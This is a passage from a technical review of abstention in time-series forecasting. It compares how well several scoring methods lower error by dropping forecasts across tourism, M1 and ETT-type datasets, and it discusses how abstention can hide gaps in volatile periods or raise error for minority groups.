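The error falls with each increase in the requested rejection rate in all six rows. At a rate of 20%, the reduction is about 14% on the monthly tourism series, 19% to 23% on the quarterly ones and 50% to 57% on M1.

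Dropping forecasts can reduce the average error more on M1 than on the monthly tourism series because a few M1 windows have enormous errors. With KAN, the worst 5% of windows account for 37% of the total error on M1 and 15% on monthly tourism, compared with 20% if errors followed an exponential distribution. Dropping the worst fifth of windows would reduce the average error to 38% of its original value on M1 and 74% on monthly tourism.

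Ranking quality doesn't explain the difference between collections. After adaptation, the best rank correlations were between 0.74 and 0.76 on all three, but the share of the oracle's gain achieved with KAN at 20% ranged from 53% to 92%. The correlation compares windows only within each series, while the average error covers the windows of all series together.

The M1 figures contain a suspicious jump. With KAN, the share of the oracle's gain rises from 41% at the 10% setting to 92% at the 20% setting. If the system dropped exactly those shares of windows, the first tenth it dropped had an average sMAPE of 0.40 and the next tenth 0.55. A score can misrank windows this way, but the same jump would appear if the "20%" threshold, which comes from earlier windows, dropped many more than 20% of the test windows.

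Abstention can change how forecasters compare. With nothing dropped, NHITS has a 16% lower error than KAN on M1, but the two are almost equal at the 20% setting. Most of KAN's disadvantage came from windows the metamodel could identify.

The alternatives show how much the choice of score matters. These are the errors at the 20% setting:

| Collection and network | Nothing dropped | Metamodel | Spread of recent sMAPE values | Variance of recent errors | Interval width | Oracle |
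|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism monthly, KAN | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
| Tourism monthly, NHITS | 0.307 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.226 |
| Tourism quarterly, KAN | 0.272 | 0.210 | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Tourism quarterly, NHITS | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.220 |
| M1 quarterly, KAN | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.054 |
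| M1 quarterly, NHITS | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.050 |

On the monthly tourism series, dropping forecasts by interval width barely helps at the 5% setting, and dropping them by error variance doesn't help at all. From the 10% setting on, both methods give lower accuracy than dropping none, and accuracy keeps falling as more forecasts are dropped.

A likely reason is that the variance score uses errors in the units of the series, while sMAPE divides by the size of the values. A region with a million visitors therefore gets a higher variance score than one with a thousand, even though large series often have smaller percentage errors. The rule would then drop some of the best forecasts. The score that uses the spread of recent sMAPE values avoids this mismatch and comes close to the metamodel on monthly tourism. On M1 with NHITS, it does better than the metamodel at the 5%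 and 10% settings, with errors of 0.098 and 0.087.

### Two energies on seven datasets

Xie and Alsinglawi tested a wider range of forecasters and datasets. They compared their structural energy, which is high when linked variables drift apart, with the energy from their own version of the Time-Energy Model (TEM). They set the thresholds on the test data, so both scores keep exactly the same share of windows. The table gives the percentage reduction in MSE at 50% coverage, with structural energy before the slash and TEM after it. A minus sign means that the kept windows had a higher error than all windows together:

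| Dataset | Autoformer | FEDformer | PatchTST | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4.1 / −1.5 | 3.9 / 0.5 | 7.6 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 4.2 |
| ETTh2 | 18.7 / 14.1 | 22.4 / 14.4 | 24.1 / −1.1 | −26.0 / 5.2 |
| ETTm1 | 11.0 / −2.2 | 11.7 / −4.8 | 9.4 / −11.2 | −1.4 / 9.7 |
| ETTm2 | −1.0 / −7.3 | 8.7 / 21.9 | 2.5 / 4.4 | −3.4 / 8.9 |
| Electricity | 9.8 / −0.2 | 15.8 / 0.6 | 15.1 / 2.6 | 20.3 / −6.6 |
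| Traffic | 3.2 / −3.3 | 0.8 / 1.6 | −3.1 / −6.0 | 6.4 / −1.4 |
| Weather | 20.5 / −12.1 | 22.8 / −5.7 | 20.7 / −5.7 | 17.7 / 7.2 |

Structural energy lowers the error in 23 of the 28 cases. The average reduction over the whole grid is 9.0% at 50% coverage, 7.5% at 70% and 4.0% at 90%. These gains are modest for the share of forecasts dropped. Xie and Alsinglawi don't report the oracle's error, so it is unclear how much further a better score could have lowered the error.

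Weather and Electricity have the largest average gains, 20% and 15%. Traffic also has many related variables, but its average gain is only 2%. Xie and Alsinglawi still list Traffic among the datasets where their method helps most, because they also count its advantage over TEM, which does badly on Traffic.

The effect also depends on the forecasting network. On ETTh2, structural energy lowers the error by 19% to 24% with three networks but raises it by 26% with TimesNet. With TimesNet, the tenth of windows with the highest energy had an average error of 0.084, about a third of the overall average of 0.263, so dropping them raised the average error of the rest. Dropping more windows raised it further. Each result comes from one training run, so it is unclear whether this reversal would happen again.

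On ETTm2, the score finds the worst windows but fails on the rest. With Autoformer, the error falls by 11.4% at 90% coverage and 8.0% at 70%, then rises to 1.0% above the full error at 50%. The published figures give the average error in each group:

| ETTm2 windows, ranked by structural energy | Average error, Autoformer |
|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 0.349 |
| Next 20% | 0.131 |
| Next 20% | 0.120 |
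| Lowest 50% | 0.174 |

The tenth of forecasts with the highest energy has twice the full average error of 0.172, so dropping it helps a lot. The next 40% are easier to forecast than the lowest-energy half, which should be the safest. The result at 50% coverage alone would therefore make the score look useless on this dataset, although it works well at 90%.

Brusokas and colleagues also report a case in which dropping more forecasts helped less. With an unmodified Timer-XL and a small training sample, FiTEM reduced error less at 27% coverage than at 42%, which they attribute to the sample's size.

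### Why the Time-Energy Model looks so different here

When TEM dropped half the forecasts (50% coverage) in Xie and Alsinglawi's tests, the error was higher than with no forecasts dropped in 14 of 28 cases, and it fell by only 0.9% on average. Brusokas and colleagues reported error reductions of up to 49.1% in their own tests.

One clear difference is that Xie and Alsinglawi rank forecasts by raw energy, without the aggregated energy or the ranking of energy intervals by past error.

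The interval ranking can correct a score that tends to be lower for worse forecasts. On Weather with Autoformer, the half of the windows with the lowest TEM energy had an error 12% above average, so the other half had an error 12% below average. A system that had learned this from earlier data could have kept the better half. Choosing the better half in all 28 cases would have raised the average error reduction from 0.9% to 5.9%, which is still less than structural energy achieves. The full method can also choose intervals in the middle of the range, so 5.9% is not necessarily its limit.

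Xie and Alsinglawi also trained the two scores differently. They trained the TEM network together with the forecaster and the structural graph, but only the structural energy had an alignment loss, which trained it on forecast errors. Without that loss, structural energy raised the error on Weather with PatchTST by 8.1%, compared with 5.7% for TEM. Much of the difference between the two scores may therefore come from training directly on errors.

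The choice of forecasters probably explains less, because the grid includes Autoformer, FEDformer and TimesNet, which Brusokas and colleagues name among the models for which they developed TEM. Finally, the 49.1% is a maximum at an unstated coverage, so it is not comparable with an average at 50% coverage.

### Dropout and error prediction

Xie and Alsinglawi's two simpler scores, Monte Carlo dropout and the error predictor, can be set beside both energies on three of the datasets. These are the reductions in MSE at 50% coverage, calculated from the published errors:

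| Dataset and forecaster | Structural energy | Dropout | Error predictor | TEM energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 24.1% | 22.5% | 12.0% | −1.1% |
| ETTh2, Autoformer | 18.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| Electricity, PatchTST | 15.1% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Electricity, Autoformer | 9.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% | −0.2% |
| Weather, PatchTST | 20.7% | 6.3% | 17.0% | −5.7% |
| Weather, Autoformer | 20.5% | 17.9% | 10.3% | −12.1% |
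| Average | 18.2% | 11.4% | 9.1% | −0.4% |

No simple score is reliably second best. Dropout nearly matches structural energy on Electricity with PatchTST but achieves less than a third of structural energy's gain on Weather with the same network. At 90% coverage, the error predictor raises the error in two cases, by 2.5% on Electricity with PatchTST and by 1% on ETTh2 with Autoformer.

The table compares the methods on six combinations where structural energy does relatively well, gaining twice as much as it does on average over all 28. The table leaves out TimesNet, ETTm2 and Traffic, which have some of the weakest results in the full grid. Dropout and the error predictor might have done better where structural energy failed, but the study doesn't test this.

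### A comparison across studies

Few published results are comparable, because a fair comparison needs the same error measure, a known share of kept windows and the error with nothing dropped. Xie and Alsinglawi's grid and Tomar and colleagues' shapelet tests meet these conditions on five shared datasets. Both keep an exact share of test windows and report MSE. After correction for dropped windows counted as zero, the shapelet results with the fine-tuned model can be set beside the two energies. Each cell gives the percentage reduction in MSE at 90%, 70% and 50% coverage, and the energy results are averages over the four networks:

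| Dataset | Shapelets | Structural energy | TEM, Xie and Alsinglawi's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −4.7 / −11.5 / −21.9 | 1.5 / 5.5 / 6.4 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.8 |
| ETTh2 | 4.1 / 4.4 / −0.3 | 2.9 / 7.3 / 9.8 | 1.5 / 4.6 / 8.1 |
| ETTm1 | −6.4 / −5.7 / −0.8 | 0.6 / 1.7 / 7.7 | 0.4 / −0.6 / −2.1 |
| ETTm2 | −4.3 / −7.0 / −5.6 | 9.8 / 9.6 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 8.5 / 7.0 |
| Traffic | 2.3 / 4.2 / 3.3 | 1.4 / 2.4 / 1.8 | −0.6 / −1.3 / −2.3 |
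| Average | −1.8 / −3.1 / −5.1 | 3.2 / 5.3 / 5.5 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 2.3 |

The comparison is still imperfect because Tomar and colleagues forecast one variable from each dataset, Xie and Alsinglawi forecast every variable, and the forecasting models differ. The table also leaves out Exchange Rate, the only dataset on which shapelets worked well, because the energy study doesn't include it. Even so, the averages are far below the largest figures in the abstracts. Dropping half the forecasts lowers the error by about 5% with the best of the three scores and raises it by about 5% with the worst.

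Other results don't fit in the table for various reasons:

- Inácio and colleagues use sMAPE on monthly and quarterly series, and they give only the requested rejection rate.
- FiTEM's results are averages over three datasets at coverages that vary from one configuration to the next.
- Feng and colleagues' tests show reductions of 1% to 15% with TimeXer when the system drops 10% of windows, but their MAE and MSE columns can't both be right.
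- Stradiotti and colleagues count coverage in steps for forecasts that the system can shorten, and they use other datasets.
- Xie and Alsinglawi's larger gains with thresholds from validation data come without the share of windows kept.

### Which forecasts users lose

An average over the kept windows doesn't measure how much users needed the dropped ones. Tomar and colleagues aim their method at critical parts of a series, where patterns change significantly or abruptly. Planners are also most likely to need help at those times. For example, an electricity company can often use last week's figures to plan for an ordinary Tuesday, but it needs a forecast for a heat wave.

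Overall coverage can hide a shortage of forecasts in volatile periods. Suppose a fifth of the windows fall in volatile periods. A system that issues 95% of forecasts in calm periods and 20% in volatile ones has a coverage of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. A user would see few gaps in most months and then get few forecasts during a crisis. Measuring coverage separately for calm and volatile periods would reveal the difference.

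If the harm from a missing forecast varies, a single threshold is no longer optimal. The argument behind Chow's rule applies to each window separately, so the penalty $\lambda$ can depend on the input, and the system should drop a window when $r(x)>\lambda(x)$. Suppose a calm window has a conditional risk of 2 and a missing-forecast penalty of 3, while a storm window has a risk of 10 and a penalty of 15. The system should issue both forecasts, but a fixed threshold of 3 would drop the storm forecast. Issuing it raises the selective risk but lowers the expected total loss, including penalties.

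### When error rises for one group

Dropping forecasts can lower the average error of those that remain but raise it for some groups of people. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with predictions of annual medical expenses from age, body mass index and other characteristics. The data covered 662 women and 338 men. Dropping the cases with the highest predicted variance lowered the error for women but raised it for men.

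They reproduced the effect in a simple simulation. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is their sum plus noise. The variance of the noise depends on the group:

| Group | Share of cases | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | $0.1X_1+0.15X_2$ |
| Minority | 10% | $0.1X_1+0.15(1-X_2)$ |

For the majority, cases with a low $X_2$ are the safest. For the minority, they are the riskiest. A score that doesn't know the group estimates the variance over both:

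$$0.9\,(0.1X_1+0.15X_2)+0.1\,\big(0.1X_1+0.15(1-X_2)\big)=0.015+0.1X_1+0.12X_2.$$

The score mainly reflects the majority's variance, so it keeps cases with a low $X_2$. With nothing dropped, both groups have an average squared error of 0.125. As coverage approaches zero, only cases with both inputs near zero remain, and the majority's error falls towards zero while the minority's rises to 0.15. The score is already the correct conditional variance for the population as a whole, so more data would not prevent the minority's error from rising.

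Ranking by $X_1$ alone avoids this problem because a low $X_1$ means less noise in both groups. The error falls from 0.125 towards 0.075 for both groups. The majority's error falls less than with the original score, and the overall error is slightly higher.

Shah and colleagues propose a criterion that they call monotonic selective risk: whenever the threshold becomes stricter, the error must not rise in any group. They prove that this holds if the system makes its predictions from a representation $\Phi(X)$ of the input that satisfies two conditions for every group $d$:

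$$\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X),d]=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)],\qquad \operatorname{Var}[Y\mid\Phi(X),d]=\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid\Phi(X)].$$

The prediction must be the conditional mean and the score the conditional variance, so that a score of 4 means an expected squared error of 4 in every group. A stricter threshold then removes the cases with the highest expected error in each group, so no group's average error can rise. A stronger condition, called sufficiency, requires that the group provide no further information about the outcome once $\Phi(X)$ is known.

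They developed two training methods to come close to meeting these conditions. One trains a separate mean and variance predictor for each group on the shared representation, then compares how well each case is fitted by its own group's predictor and by a predictor picked at random. A penalty on the difference pushes the network towards a representation for which the choice of predictor doesn't matter. The other method trains separate networks for the mean and the variance, and uses squared errors in the penalty instead of likelihoods. Both require group labels during training but not for prediction.

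Shah and colleagues tested the methods on the medical expenses, on crime rates in US communities and on the test scores of infants who had a low birth weight. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over five runs, before and after adding the penalty:

| Data and method | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses, likelihood | 0.0442 → 0.0167 | 0.0342 → 0.0207 | 0.0371 → 0.0195 |
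| Medical expenses, squared error | 0.0175 → 0.0120 | 0.0129 → 0.0087 | 0.0142 → 0.0099 |
| Crime, likelihood | 0.0345 → 0.0296 | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0075 → 0.0079 |
| Crime, squared error | 0.0442 → 0.0375 | 0.0060 → 0.0082 | 0.0101 → 0.0117 |
| Infants, treated, likelihood | 0.3509 → 0.2849 | 0.2000 → 0.2024 | 0.3053 → 0.2435 |
| Infants, untreated, likelihood | 0.1983 → 0.1877 | 0.2144 → 0.2169 | 0.2041 → 0.2017 |

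The minority's area falls in every row, by 5% to 62%. On the crime data, this improvement comes with a worse overall result, as the overall area rises by 5% with one method and 16% with the other. The evidence is also limited. The medical test set was a fifth of the data, or about 200 people, perhaps 70 of them men, and only a handful of men remain at low coverage. Results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0218 for the minority's original area of 0.0442.

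None of these datasets is a time series, but the same thing could happen in forecasting. Suppose 90% of a shop's products have volatile sales in summer and the other 10% in winter. A score that ignores product type will learn to drop summer windows. For the winter products, it then keeps the bad forecasts and drops the good ones. Forecasters usually know which series a window comes from, so they can include product type in the score and compare each type's errors before and after dropping.

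Monotonic selective risk doesn't prevent a group from losing all its coverage. If every forecast for small shops has a conditional risk of 5 and every forecast for large shops has a conditional risk of 2, a threshold of 3 drops all the forecasts for small shops but still satisfies the criterion, because no group's remaining forecasts get worse.
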